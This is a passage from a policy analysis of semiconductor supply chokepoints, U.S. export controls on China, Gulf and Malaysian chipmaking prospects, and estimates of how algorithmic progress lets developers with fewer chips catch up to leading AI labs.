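The times are rough estimates, partly based on how quickly companies have built packaging plants in India. Kaynes went from foundation stone to production in 14 months (Design & Reuse, 2026), and CG Semi did so in 27 months (Prokerala, *5 semiconductor plants likely to be operational in India by 2026 end*, 2026). Both used Southeast Asian expertise. CG Semi trained operators in Malaysia and has a Thai technology partner, and Kaynes works with Globetronics of Malaysia. Customers would still need months to test chips from a new plant, and replacing a whole country's industry would take longer than building one factory.

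Toolmaking looks like Southeast Asia's best source of leverage. Lam Research's largest factory is in Penang, Malaysia, and Applied Materials builds many of its machines in Singapore. But both companies are American, and they control the designs, the software and the supply of many critical parts. If Malaysia refused to join a coalition, it could perhaps seize some finished machines, but it could not keep making them for long. Lam's customers would face delays for a year or two while the company expanded elsewhere.

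Malaysia's advanced packaging fails the test for a different reason. China can already package its own accelerators, so a coalition would need Malaysia's packaging plants to track chips but not to deny China accelerators.

### The Gulf's chipmaking plans

Abu Dhabi has invested in chipmaking since 2009, when a state investment company took over AMD's factories and turned them into GlobalFoundries. GlobalFoundries stopped developing its 7 nm process in 2018 because of the cost. At the end of 2025, Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi state fund, still owned about four-fifths of the company, whose fabs are in the United States, Germany and Singapore. Abu Dhabi also planned a fab in the emirate but never built it.

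A foreign foundry might still build a fab in the Gulf. In September 2024 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that TSMC and Samsung had each discussed building large factory complexes in the United Arab Emirates, which together could cost more than $100 billion. The obstacles included a shortage of engineers, the need to purify desalinated water and American fears that chips would reach China. Bloomberg reported in May 2025 that TSMC was still considering a complex there and had discussed it with American officials. Neither company had committed to a fab in the country by the end of 2025.

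Saudi Arabia's plans are less advanced. In 2022 it talked with Foxconn about a $9 billion factory for chips and other electronics, but no fab followed. Its National Semiconductor Hub, launched in 2024, aims to attract 50 chip design companies by 2030. Design companies without fabs rely on existing foundries to make their chips, so meeting that target would not create another source of chips.

Data centres make the UAE and Saudi Arabia large users of accelerators. In November 2025 the United States authorised G42 of the UAE and Humain of Saudi Arabia each to buy up to the equivalent of 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, or roughly 80,000 H100-equivalents. By the calculation used earlier for Huawei's chips, a cluster of that size could perform about 1.4 × 10²⁶ operations in 90 days, about 140 times the limit in Scher and colleagues' draft agreement.

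The planned sites are much larger. OpenAI and G42 are developing a one-gigawatt data centre in Abu Dhabi. If each GB300 needs about 2 kilowatts, including cooling and networking, the site could hold 500,000 of them. Together they would have more computing power than all the accelerators Huawei is expected to make in 2026. A coalition that wanted to limit training would therefore need to inspect the Gulf's data centres, or stop supplying them before they grew that large.

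### How long a new entrant needs

| Project | Milestones | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Amkor, Arizona | Start of construction to advanced packaging | Over 2 years, planned |
| TSMC, Arizona | Start of construction to 4 nm-class volume production | About 3½ years |
| Tata, Dholera | Approval to first wafer | 4 to 5 years, expected |
| Rapidus, Japan | Founding to volume production of AI chips | At least 5½ years, planned |
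| CXMT, China | Founding to small quantities of HBM3E | 10 years |
| SMIC, China | 90 nm to 7 nm-class production | About 16 years |

TSMC was fast in Arizona because it copied a process it already ran in Taiwan. A company without such a process has to develop or license one, which takes longer even with generous public funding. NITI Aayog estimates that a fab typically takes four to five years to start production, plus several quarters to improve yields and test reliability.

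The next table applies these times to a project that wins approval in 2027. Malaysia's packaging could come sooner because Intel is already expanding there.

| Product | Earliest date if an established foreign company builds the plant | Earliest date for local companies |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced packages | 2028 to 2030 in Malaysia, 2030 or 2031 elsewhere | 2033 to 2035 |
| HBM, including the memory dies | About 2032 | Late 2030s |
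| Leading-edge logic | 2032 or 2033 | Late 2030s, more likely the 2040s |

NITI Aayog wants India to master CoWoS and the joining of HBM to logic by 2035, which is close to the date estimated here for local packaging. Local logic could arrive earlier than estimated if a country obtained a licence like the one IBM gave Rapidus. But Rapidus is behind schedule even though Japan already had experienced engineers, toolmakers and materials companies. If Tata advanced from 90 nm at SMIC's pace, it would reach 7 nm in about 2044.

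A fab that starts production in 2032 would not immediately make its host a necessary member. If TSMC built one in Abu Dhabi and the Emirates then broke with the coalition, the fab's output would soon fall without foreign service engineers and spare parts. It could supply outsiders for long only if someone outside the coalition could maintain or replace its tools. China is unlikely to have EUV machines in volume before about 2033 to 2037, and even then its parts might not fit ASML's machines. A new necessary member is therefore plausible no earlier than the mid-2030s, and only if a leading foundry commits to a site soon.

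### Diversion, capital and energy

Some of these states already handle chips that outsiders want. In 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers that had gone on to Malaysia and may have contained restricted Nvidia chips. Since July 2025 Malaysia has required a permit to export American AI chips. Outsiders can also use chips without importing them. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that four Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with suitcases of hard drives and trained AI models on about 300 rented servers.

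Customs officers and data-centre inspectors in Singapore, Malaysia and the UAE could find diverted chips that suppliers would miss. This is a good reason to seek cooperation from these countries well before any of them makes leading-edge chips. Singapore and the UAE have signed Pax Silica, but Malaysia is not among the reported signatories.

But a state that only passes chips on depends on someone else to supply them. If Malaysia let South Korean HBM go to Huawei, South Korea could stop the shipments. That would disrupt legitimate factories in Malaysia and would not recover memory already sold, so a coalition would much rather have Malaysia's help. But it could still cut off Malaysia's supply, which it could not do to a state that made its own HBM.

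Gulf money could pay for fabs elsewhere, but China's chipmakers mainly lack EUV machines and good memory, which money cannot buy while the supplier states refuse to sell. The Gulf states would probably hurt American AI companies more by withdrawing their investment, since Abu Dhabi's fund MGX has backed both OpenAI and xAI. The Gulf's cheap energy is also more useful to companies that have chips but cannot get power for them quickly. That describes many American developers better than Chinese ones, because China has plenty of electricity and too few advanced accelerators.

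## Do export controls lengthen or shorten the chokepoints?

Export controls have probably done both. They have kept China's output of AI chips small, but they have probably also brought forward the year when China can do without foreign chipmaking tools. For EUV machines and HBM, the inputs China finds hardest to replace, the controls will probably delay China more than they help it until at least 2030. For etching and deposition machines, which Chinese firms already made fairly well, the controls have mostly helped China's toolmakers.

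### The controls since 2022

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | The US restricts sales to China of AI accelerators and tools for advanced chips |
| July to September 2023 | Japan and the Netherlands restrict some of their own tools |
| October 2023 | The US adds the weaker accelerators that Nvidia had designed for China |
| September 2024 | The Netherlands requires licences for two older immersion DUV models |
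| December 2024 | The US restricts HBM and more kinds of tools |
| April to August 2025 | The US stops sales of Nvidia's H20, another chip designed for China, then allows them again |
| January 2026 | The US starts considering sales of Nvidia's stronger H200 case by case |
| November 2026 | The US restricts Chinese companies' remote use of accelerators abroad |

The latest rule took effect on 19 November 2026. Suppliers need a licence if they know that a data centre will provide Chinese companies with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", according to a law firm's summary, Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A chip's total processing performance is its peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. For an H100, this is 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800, so the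 limit equals about 760 H100s.

The rule also requires licences for most advanced chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. Singapore is a founding signatory of Pax Silica, so joining does not guarantee easier access to American chips.

### The H200 and Beijing's response

The H200 has the same peak speed as the H100 but more and faster memory. President Trump agreed in 2025 to let approved Chinese customers buy it. Washington approved ten buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, and imposed a 25% tariff by routing the chips through the United States, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

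Beijing then became the main obstacle. In July 2026 a US official told Congress that exports had so far been "minimal" (AsiaOne 2026, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*). China was preparing to let its leading AI companies buy a limited number, possibly fewer than 200,000 in total, according to *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (The Straits Times 2026). Analysts quoted in *Game-changer?* (Feng 2026) thought Beijing wanted to ease a temporary shortage of training chips without giving up on self-sufficiency. ByteDance and Tencent received the first deliveries in August. Each reportedly had American permission for up to 100,000 chips but had to keep most of them outside mainland China (James 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*).

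Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of these chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. On 17 November it said it had stopped shipping them, but did not explain why. If each chip cost $25,000 to $30,000, Nvidia sold 80,000 to 96,000 of them, with about a tenth of the total computing power of the chips that Huawei will probably make in 2026.

Reuters also reported that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports. That number is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's sales of $2.4 billion, which would come to only $4,000 per chip. If it is roughly right, Beijing kept out about two-thirds as much computing power as Huawei makes in a year.

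### The case that controls prolong the chokepoints

Restrictions on tools, especially EUV machines, have made it hard for Chinese foundries to get beyond 7 nm. *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*, a critique of the controls from the Washington think tank CSIS, acknowledges this effect. It also notes that China's chip output fell by 9.8% in 2022, but the controls began only in October of that year, so they cannot explain much of the fall.

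The gap in computing power has grown too, even by McGuire's generous estimates of Huawei's output. In CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel*, Barath Harithas projected that the United States would have 14.3 million accelerators at the end of 2025 and China 4.6 million, including about 2.7 million Nvidia chips designed to comply with American rules. Without those chips, the American lead would have been more than seven to one instead of three to one, so the controls left China with much more computing power than a complete ban would have.

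Harithas thinks that even if the United States has a large national lead, China could match the largest American training runs for a time by concentrating its chips in one laboratory. He expects that approach to fail once a single run needs millions of chips. On this view, controls become more effective as training runs grow, provided China's own production does not catch up.

Smuggled chips weaken the controls, but nobody has a reliable count. Harithas left them out of his figures because he could not measure them. By those figures, China would have needed another 2.5 million chips to reduce the American lead to two to one.

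Chips that Chinese companies use abroad may matter more. Critics cited by Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) say that as much as 20% of Nvidia's revenue comes from demand linked to China. If computing power is proportional to revenue, that share would be 4.6 million H100-equivalents in 2026, about five times Huawei's output. The estimate is probably too high, but even a quarter of it would exceed Huawei's output. Access to these chips makes the controls less effective at limiting Chinese AI, but it also gives Chinese developers less reason to buy domestic accelerators.

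A growing gap in computing power also doesn't prove that a chokepoint will last longer. The gap measures how much the controls deny China today, but how long a chokepoint lasts depends on how fast China learns to make the missing input. Nvidia can pull further ahead while Chinese toolmakers learn to replace ASML's machines.

### The case that controls shorten them

Chinese toolmakers used to have trouble selling to Chinese fabs, which preferred foreign machines because they worked better. Years of government pressure had not changed that. Once the fabs feared losing their foreign suppliers, they had a reason to buy worse Chinese machines and help the toolmakers improve them.

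| Chinese-made equipment | Share of the Chinese market |
|---|---|
| All types, before the controls | 10–15% |
| All types, 2024 | 25% |
| All types, 2025 | 35% |
| Etching and thin-film deposition, recent | 40% |
| Lithography, 2025 | 18% |

China requires that domestic toolmakers supply at least half the equipment for new capacity, which guarantees them sales even if Washington relaxes its controls. If the requirement applies to a fab's equipment as a whole, the fab can probably comply by buying Chinese etching, deposition and cleaning machines and still import its lithography machines.

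American toolmakers told CSIS that their sales to China were still growing, but much more slowly than they would if Chinese fabs were not replacing American equipment. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, says limits on sales will make Chinese rivals develop their own tools faster (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). Dassen has an interest in continued sales, but the figures in the table support his argument for many kinds of equipment.

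These figures support that view less well for the tools that matter most to AI chips. CSIS thinks the gains probably reflect sales of equipment for older processes. The 18% in lithography probably reflects mostly machines for older chips, because the toolmaker SMEE still ships nothing finer than 90 nm-class machines. A Chinese fab that buys 90% of its equipment from domestic suppliers can still depend entirely on ASML for lithography.

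Chinese firms' market share can also rise without any increase in their production. If they sell 1 million accelerators and Nvidia sells 2 million, their share is a third. A ban on Nvidia's sales would raise it to 100%, even if Chinese firms made no more chips. TrendForce's forecast, cited by CSIS, that domestic firms will have half of China's AI chip market in 2026 may therefore partly reflect the loss of foreign sales. This is less of a problem for equipment shares, because China's total equipment purchases have grown.

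### What China would have done anyway

China wanted to make its own chips long before the 2022 export controls. The lithography company SMEE was founded in 2002, and the government began its largest chip programme in 2014 and 2015. CSIS estimates that this effort has received $150 billion in public funding. The government wanted domestic companies to supply 70% of the country's chips by 2025, but they supplied only about 30%.

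The Made in China 2025 plan set a 30% target for equipment. If China would have met that target without controls, the controls added only 5 percentage points to the 2025 share. If the share would have stayed at its earlier 10–15%, they added 20 to 25 points. The effect is probably nearer the upper end, because China had missed its broader target for chips by a wide margin and fabs had shown little interest in domestic tools.

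EUV is different because without controls China could have bought the machines. SMIC ordered one in 2018, but ASML never received permission to deliver it. If sales had gone ahead, China would have had less reason to pay for the Shenzhen prototype and might have depended on ASML for much longer. But SMIC would also have had EUV machines in its fabs, and a coalition would have lost most of its leverage because it could have threatened only to withhold parts, service and newer models.

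The controls could slightly shorten the wait for a Chinese EUV machine. Suppose the programme would have taken 15 years without controls, and the extra money and customers the controls brought in made it 20% faster, cutting the time to 12½ years. If the loss of foreign parts and expertise also added 20% to the work, it would again take 15. Nobody has good enough data to choose between these numbers, but controls that modestly speed up the programme can still deny China EUV chips for more than a decade.

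### Evidence that could separate the effects

Researchers could compare equipment that the controls restrict with equipment that China can still buy freely:

estimated effect = rise in Chinese share of restricted tools − rise in Chinese share of unrestricted tools

The comparison would need shares from several years before 2022 to check that both groups of tools had been growing at similar rates. It would probably underestimate the effect of the controls, because Chinese fabs may also replace unrestricted tools in case Washington restricts them later. Lithography's low share, despite the early EUV restrictions, suggests that technical difficulty matters more than demand, but one year's figure doesn't show how fast the share is rising.

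Data from advanced production lines would be more useful than national market shares. If SMIC's 7 nm lines used mostly Chinese tools and had good yields, the case that controls shorten the chokepoints would be much stronger. A sharp rise in research budgets after October 2022 would suggest that the controls caused it, while steady growth from 2015 would suggest that China was following its existing plan.

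The H200 sales were a partial test because they temporarily loosened one control. Georgetown researcher Jacob Feldgoise told Technopolis News that Beijing would rather build demand for Chinese chips than keep relying on better Nvidia hardware. This suggests that loosening the controls now would do little to slow China's drive for self-sufficiency. It is weaker evidence about what would have happened if the United States had never imposed them, because Beijing may have become less willing to depend on Nvidia after 2022.

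### The MATCH Act

The Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act, or MATCH Act, would close gaps between U.S. export controls and those of U.S. allies. Members of both parties introduced it in April 2026. The bill directs the Commerce Department to identify "chokepoint" equipment that China and other adversaries cannot make themselves, such as immersion DUV machines, according to Senator Ricketts's office (2026). As introduced, it would ban sales of DUV lithography systems throughout China and write restrictions on five Chinese chip companies into law (Tom's Hardware, *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*). It would also ban servicing of restricted machines. The bill also covers components (U.S. House of Representatives, *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act*), which matters because Chinese toolmakers still import many of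 theirs.

The MATCH Act would give allies 150 days to adopt equivalent controls, after which Commerce would apply the foreign direct product rule to their equipment. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* describes this as the end of a grace period, because Washington used to tighten its own rules first and give the Netherlands and Japan time to follow. AlgeriaTech's *Beyond EUV* also lists South Korea and Taiwan among the main allies affected. These four allies and the United States are the five core supplier states.

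The delay would give Chinese companies time to stock up. ASML deploys about 130 immersion machines a year, or about 53 in 150 days. If a third of those went to China, Chinese companies would get about 18 before the deadline, nearly as many as Aishengna plans to make in all of 2027.

The MATCH Act is not yet law. On 3 December 2026 Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill (Faisal, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, 2026). Negotiators had replaced its ban on servicing with a requirement for American permission. But Senator Ruben Gallego has since said that the Act is too broad and may slip to 2027 unless Congress amends it in time (IO+, *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027*, 8 December 2026). If it became law at the end of 2026, the allies' deadline would be about the end of May 2027.

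### Why servicing matters

Servicing controls would affect the machines China already has, unlike a ban on new sales. Those machines need repairs, software updates and trained operators, and the MATCH Act would restrict all three, according to *Dutch PM to Press Trump on MATCH Act* (Faisal, 2026).

Production of advanced chips would probably fall first, because multipatterning depends on precise alignment. A machine that had drifted slightly might still print 28 nm chips but ruin many 7 nm ones. If SMIC's machines ran 70% of the time instead of 90%, and the share of chips lost in each of 30 extra passes rose from 0.5% to 1%, output of working chips would fall by about a third.

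Losing a third of SMIC's advanced output would not necessarily stop Huawei, which currently needs only a small part of that output. CXMT is probably more vulnerable, because it also depends on imported DUV machines and its memory already limits how many accelerators Huawei can make. Servicing controls that covered CXMT could therefore reduce China's AI computing power more than controls on SMIC alone.

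China would learn to do more of its own maintenance if ASML's engineers left. It could take parts from idle machines and train local technicians, though precise optics and alignment systems would be hard to repair without ASML. A permanent withdrawal would probably hurt China most in the first few years, then gradually less. The licence requirement now in the bill would be more flexible than a ban, since Washington could allow repairs at fabs that make ordinary chips and refuse them at SMIC's 7 nm lines.

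## How far does algorithmic progress reduce the need for leading-edge chips?

At published rates of algorithmic progress, a developer with 4% of the leader's present computing power could match the leader's present models in about one to three years. By then the leader would have applied the same improvements to far more chips and built better models. Chip controls can therefore delay an outsider's first dangerous model by a few years but keep the outsider behind the leader for much longer.

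### Measuring algorithmic efficiency

Algorithmic efficiency is how little computing power a developer needs to reach a given level of AI capability. It improves when researchers find better model designs, training methods or data. If a model took 3 × 10²⁴ operations with an old method and a new method matches it with 10²⁴, efficiency has tripled.

Researchers estimate the gains from algorithmic progress in two main ways. The first is to collect many published models, estimate how much of the improvement over time came from extra computing power, and credit the rest to algorithms. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) points out that economists estimate productivity growth similarly. The second is to run an ablation, which means removing one improvement from a model, retraining it, and measuring how much more computing power it needs to match its earlier performance. Ablations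 isolate causes better, but they require repeated training, so researchers mostly run them on small models.

### How soon an outsider catches up

Suppose the leader's best model today took computing power C, and an outsider can spend a constant share s of that amount on a model. If the computing power needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor g every year, the leader's present capability will cost C/gᵗ after t years. The outsider can afford it when sC = C/gᵗ, which gives

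t = ln(1/s) / ln(g)

Huawei's expected output in 2026 is a little under 4% of Nvidia's, so the middle row is a rough guide to China's position.

| Outsider's share | Years at g = 3 | Years at g = 10 | Years at g = 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.1 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| 4% | 2.9 | 1.4 | 0.8 |
| 1% | 4.2 | 2.0 | 1.1 |

Tighter controls bring diminishing returns because the time depends on the logarithm of the share. A coalition that cut the outsider's share from 4% to 1% would gain 1.3 years at g = 3 and only about four months at g = 60.

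Nvidia's best accelerator is nearly seven times as fast as Huawei's Ascend 950. By the same formula, an outsider with as many chips as the leader, each a seventh as fast, would need 1.8 years to make up the difference at g = 3 and about ten months at g = 10.

These times are uncertain, partly because they assume that the outsider's computing power stays constant, although China's is growing. If the outsider's computing power doubled every year, the 2.9 years would shrink to 1.8. The estimates also assume that the outsider puts as large a share of its chips into one training run as the leader does, which a determined government could arrange but a group of competing companies might not.

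The most doubtful assumption is that the outsider can use every new algorithm immediately and for free. If it learns of each improvement a year late, it catches up a year later. AI companies try to keep their methods secret. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits most of the evidence that METR, a group that evaluates AI models, found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it to protect "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026), which models how developers with small budgets catch up, acknowledges that secrecy could slow them substantially. In that model they still catch up eventually, as long as some progress remains public.

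### Why estimates run from 3 to 60 times a year

Barnett cites estimates of g from 3 to 60. The range is so wide mainly because researchers measure different things.

| What the estimate measures | Gain per year | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power for a given accuracy at predicting text, 2012–2023 | about 2.5× | Pretraining only |
| Computing power for a given benchmark score in small models, 2019–2025 | about 1.9× | Pretraining, including better data |
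| Rumoured gains inside AI companies | 10× | Probably depends on the company |
| Computing power for later models to match a leader's benchmark score | up to 60× | Data, post-training and copying from leaders |
| Price of running a model with a given benchmark score | 13× | Also cheaper hardware and competition |

The first estimate, which covers hundreds of published language models, is a 22,000-fold gain over 11 years, or about 2.5-fold a year, according to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025). The paper also cites a criticism that the method confuses algorithmic gains with the effects of larger training runs, which may have inflated the total about tenfold. Correcting for that would lower the annual gain to twofold. Both figures cover only pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. They leave out post-training,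 in which developers teach the model to follow instructions, reason and use tools.

Algorithmic progress looks much faster when improvements in training data are counted. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, combined public model designs and public collections of text from each year between 2019 and 2025. They trained small models on the combinations and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data reduced the computing power needed for the same performance by a factor of 12.0, and better model designs reduced it by a factor of 3.7. Together, these gains amount to about a 1.9-fold reduction per year, compared with 1.2-fold from better model designs alone.

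The figure of 60 comes from Aaron Scher, a colleague of Barnett's, who in 2025 compared models that reached the same benchmark scores at different dates. This comparison is closer to an outsider's situation, because later developers benefit from everything the field has learned, including about post-training. But they can also raise their scores by training on a leading model's answers or training for the benchmarks, so part of the gain may not carry over to other tasks.

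Prices follow a similar pattern. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls 13-fold a year on average. It falls 75-fold a year just after a model first reaches the score, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. They suggest that companies can charge extra for a new capability until competitors arrive. These are prices for running models, so they are poor evidence about training costs, but they suggest that a single constant g is too simple.

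Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, guesses how companies arrive at the rumoured 10-fold gains. In an example with invented numbers, a company uses 3 × 10²⁵ operations for its 2026 model, calculates that its 2025 methods would have needed 10²⁶ to match it, and reports a gain of about 3.3-fold. Testing the new methods at the previous year's scale of 10²⁵ might have shown a gain of only 2.5-fold, because some methods work better in larger runs.

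For an outsider, 3 is probably too low because it leaves out post-training, and 60 is probably too high because it rewards good benchmark scores. A value around 10 seems a reasonable middle guess, though nobody has measured it directly for a follower with few chips. At that value, a developer with a 4% share would lag the leader by about a year and a half, plus any delay in learning the leader's methods.

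### Do the gains depend on large training runs?

An outsider with few chips will gain less from new algorithms if they work best in very large training runs. Gundlach and colleagues found evidence of this by removing improvements one at a time from a small transformer, the design behind most current language models. Most of the improvements had each saved less than half of the computing power. In a comparison with an older design called an LSTM, multiplying the separate gains predicted a 21.7-fold gain, but the improvements together gave only 7.9-fold. Even after adding other published improvements, they could explain less than a 100-fold gain at small scale, far below 22,000-fold.

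They then trained transformers and LSTMs of several sizes, none with more than 29 million parameters. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing power as the transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one, so the transformer's advantage grew with the size of the run. By extrapolating to the scale of 2023 models, they could account for a 3,360-fold gain in efficiency. The switch to transformers and a better balance between model size and training data made up 88% of that gain on a logarithmic scale. The extrapolation is long, since the largest models of 2023 were thousands of times bigger than the ones they trained.

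A 100-fold gain in algorithmic efficiency over 11 years is only 1.5-fold a year. At that rate, a developer with a 4% share would need nearly eight years to catch up. But that rate applies to very small training runs, and China can do much larger ones. Huawei's 2026 chips could together perform about 1.5 × 10²⁷ operations in 90 days, more than enough to get the full benefit of a transformer. Scale would hold China back only if the next algorithmic improvements required even larger runs.

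Davidson's invented numbers for one method illustrate how its gain can depend on the size of the run. The gain is 1.1-fold in a run of 10²⁰ operations and fourfold at 10²⁵. If it rises smoothly in between, a developer with 4% of the larger amount would get a gain of about 2.8-fold. If all algorithmic progress followed this pattern, catching up would take roughly a third longer.

A more extreme case would stop the outsider altogether. In an appendix, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* sets out a model in which capability equals

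min(A, T) × T

where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is the computing power for training. Better algorithms help only until A equals T. If the leader's algorithms already match its computing power, an outsider with 4% as much could never exceed 0.04², or 0.16%, of the leader's present capability score, however good its algorithms became.

Algorithms may not have to work this way. The paper also suggests that developers may have found methods that suit large runs because they were making their runs larger. A country short of chips would have more reason to look for methods that suit small runs. Data could also favour the outsider, since Patel and Han think careful data selection helps small models more than large ones. Scale dependence will probably make catching up take somewhat longer, but little evidence suggests that it would stop an outsider of China's size.

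### The fall in pretraining loss in 2026

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), published by OpenAI in November 2026, provides unusually detailed evidence about pretraining. It reports measurements of log-perplexity, also called pretraining loss. Researchers calculate this by taking the negative natural logarithm of the probability a model gave to each piece of text that actually came next, then averaging the results (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*). A lower score means better predictions.

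*OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) reports that GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, while a model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking mathematics. A score of 0.99 means the model typically gave the correct next piece of text a probability of 37%, and a score of 0.76 means it gave 47%.

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed the scores of 13 OpenAI models for METR. They found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. Going from GPT-4's score to 0.76 would take almost seven years at the old rate and one year at the new rate.

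This does not mean that g is seven times as high as before. Better algorithms and more computing power both reduce loss, and OpenAI's chart shows dates but not training compute. Raschka would like to see the same scores plotted against compute. That would help show how much of the fall an outsider could reproduce with better methods and how much would require more chips.

A LessWrong user, gw (2026), suggests a less dramatic explanation in *gw's Shortform*: OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of research at once, using computing power that was already in place. If this is right, the steep fall is partly a one-off, and forecasters should not project it several years ahead. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, adds that the test set was small and that the scores may not account for a change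 in how OpenAI's models divide up text.

Loss also doesn't measure much of what makes models useful. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's pretraining scores hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, so nearly all the progress came from post-training and reasoning. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026), which published Anthropic's loss curve in response to OpenAI's, makes the same point about reinforcement learning, the main method of post-training.

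Pachocki wants AI companies to use loss in shared safety limits. Developers could not get around such a limit by making pretraining more efficient, as they could with a limit on computing power. But inspectors would need access to a developer's models, so the limit would do little to restrain an outsider that refused inspection.

### Cheaper access for followers, better performance for leaders

Falling costs help every developer, including the leader. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, separate two effects. The access effect is that a given level of performance becomes cheaper, so more developers can reach it. The cost of training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test fell from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021, because hardware became cheaper and algorithms improved. The performance effect is that a given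 budget buys a better model, so the developers with the largest budgets stay ahead.

The table shows both effects when g is 3. The outsider's computing power stays at 4% of the leader's present level, while the leader's grows 2.5-fold a year. The computing power of newly sold AI chips has grown at that rate since 2024, according to *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (You). Effective computing power is the amount a developer would need to get the same result with today's algorithms.

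| Years from now | Outsider's effective computing power | Leader's effective computing power | Leader's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.04 | 1 | 25× |
| 1 | 0.12 | 7.5 | 63× |
| 2 | 0.36 | 56 | 156× |
| 3 | 1.08 | 422 | 391× |

In year three the outsider passes the leader's present level, even though the leader's advantage has grown from 25-fold to almost 400-fold. If a model at that level could help design a biological weapon, the chip controls would have delayed the danger by three years. But if the coalition mainly wanted to keep its own developers ahead, the controls would be working better than they do now.

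The two aims can conflict. Pilz and colleagues expect dangerous capabilities to appear first in the largest developers' models, which gives governments some warning before others can reproduce them. The coalition could use that time to build defences, for instance by using its better models to find and fix software flaws. But the faster its own developers advance, the sooner the warning period for each new danger begins. In fields such as biotechnology, where attack may be much easier than defence, a better model might not help enough.

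A lead also matters less once performance reaches a ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits have been more than 99% accurate since the early 2000s, so extra computing power brings almost no benefit there. Nobody knows whether the most dangerous uses of AI have such a ceiling.

Algorithmic progress also weakens fixed limits on training, such as the 10²⁴ operations in Scher and colleagues' draft agreement. If g were 10, a run of that size in three years would be as effective as one of 10²⁷ operations today, close to the estimated training compute of the largest models of 2026. A coalition would have to keep lowering the limit or restrict algorithmic research. But Gundlach and colleagues suspect that growing computing power has driven much of the apparent improvement in algorithms, so a ban on large runs might itself slow progress.

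### What increases the need for chips

The catch-up formula covers training, but developers also need chips to run their models. Reasoning models write out many intermediate steps before they answer, and each step takes computing power. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of faster progress on three of four measures of capability and attributed it to reasoning models. Some capability therefore now depends on how many chips a developer can use for each question.

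How much the need for chips protects a coalition depends on which threats it fears. Barnett notes that a few graphics processors can run a model that took many thousands to train. A small group that wanted advice on one weapon would therefore not need a data centre, but a state that wanted AI agents throughout its economy and armed forces would need a great many chips.

Capacity to run agents rose 4.6-fold in a year while raw computing power rose 2.6-fold, according to Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports an upper estimate of nearly 2 billion agents that could soon exist if they ran on cheap models. Most would probably be in the United States, which has received 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022, compared with about 10% for China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. If agents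 were spread in proportion to chips, the United States could run about seven times as many as China.

Falling prices partly offset the need for leading-edge chips. OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a test of advanced science for about 30 cents per question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents per question, by Roodman and Bye's estimate. An outsider can run today's models much more cheaply each year, but it will still run fewer of them than a rival with more chips.

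Chips could become even more important as AI systems take on research, because they would then help determine how fast algorithms improve. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, concludes that AI labour has already roughly doubled the speed of progress without a shortage of computing power for experiments, though he thinks one could still come later. A country with few chips could run fewer AI systems as researchers and fewer experiments, so it would depend more on learning what the leaders had found. Secrecy would then give the coalition a larger advantage than it does now.

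### What lets outsiders manage with fewer chips

Distillation means training a model on the answers of a stronger one, which provides some of the benefit of the stronger model's training without repeating it. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek trained six smaller models on about 800,000 examples, mostly generated by its reasoning model R1. One of them did better than a model of the same size that DeepSeek had trained directly with large-scale reinforcement learning.

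An outsider that can distil a leader's model may therefore catch up sooner than the formula predicts. Distillation is less useful for taking the lead, since somebody has to train the stronger model first. Chip controls cannot prevent distillation, but AI companies can make it harder by verifying customers' identities and watching for accounts that collect answers in bulk.

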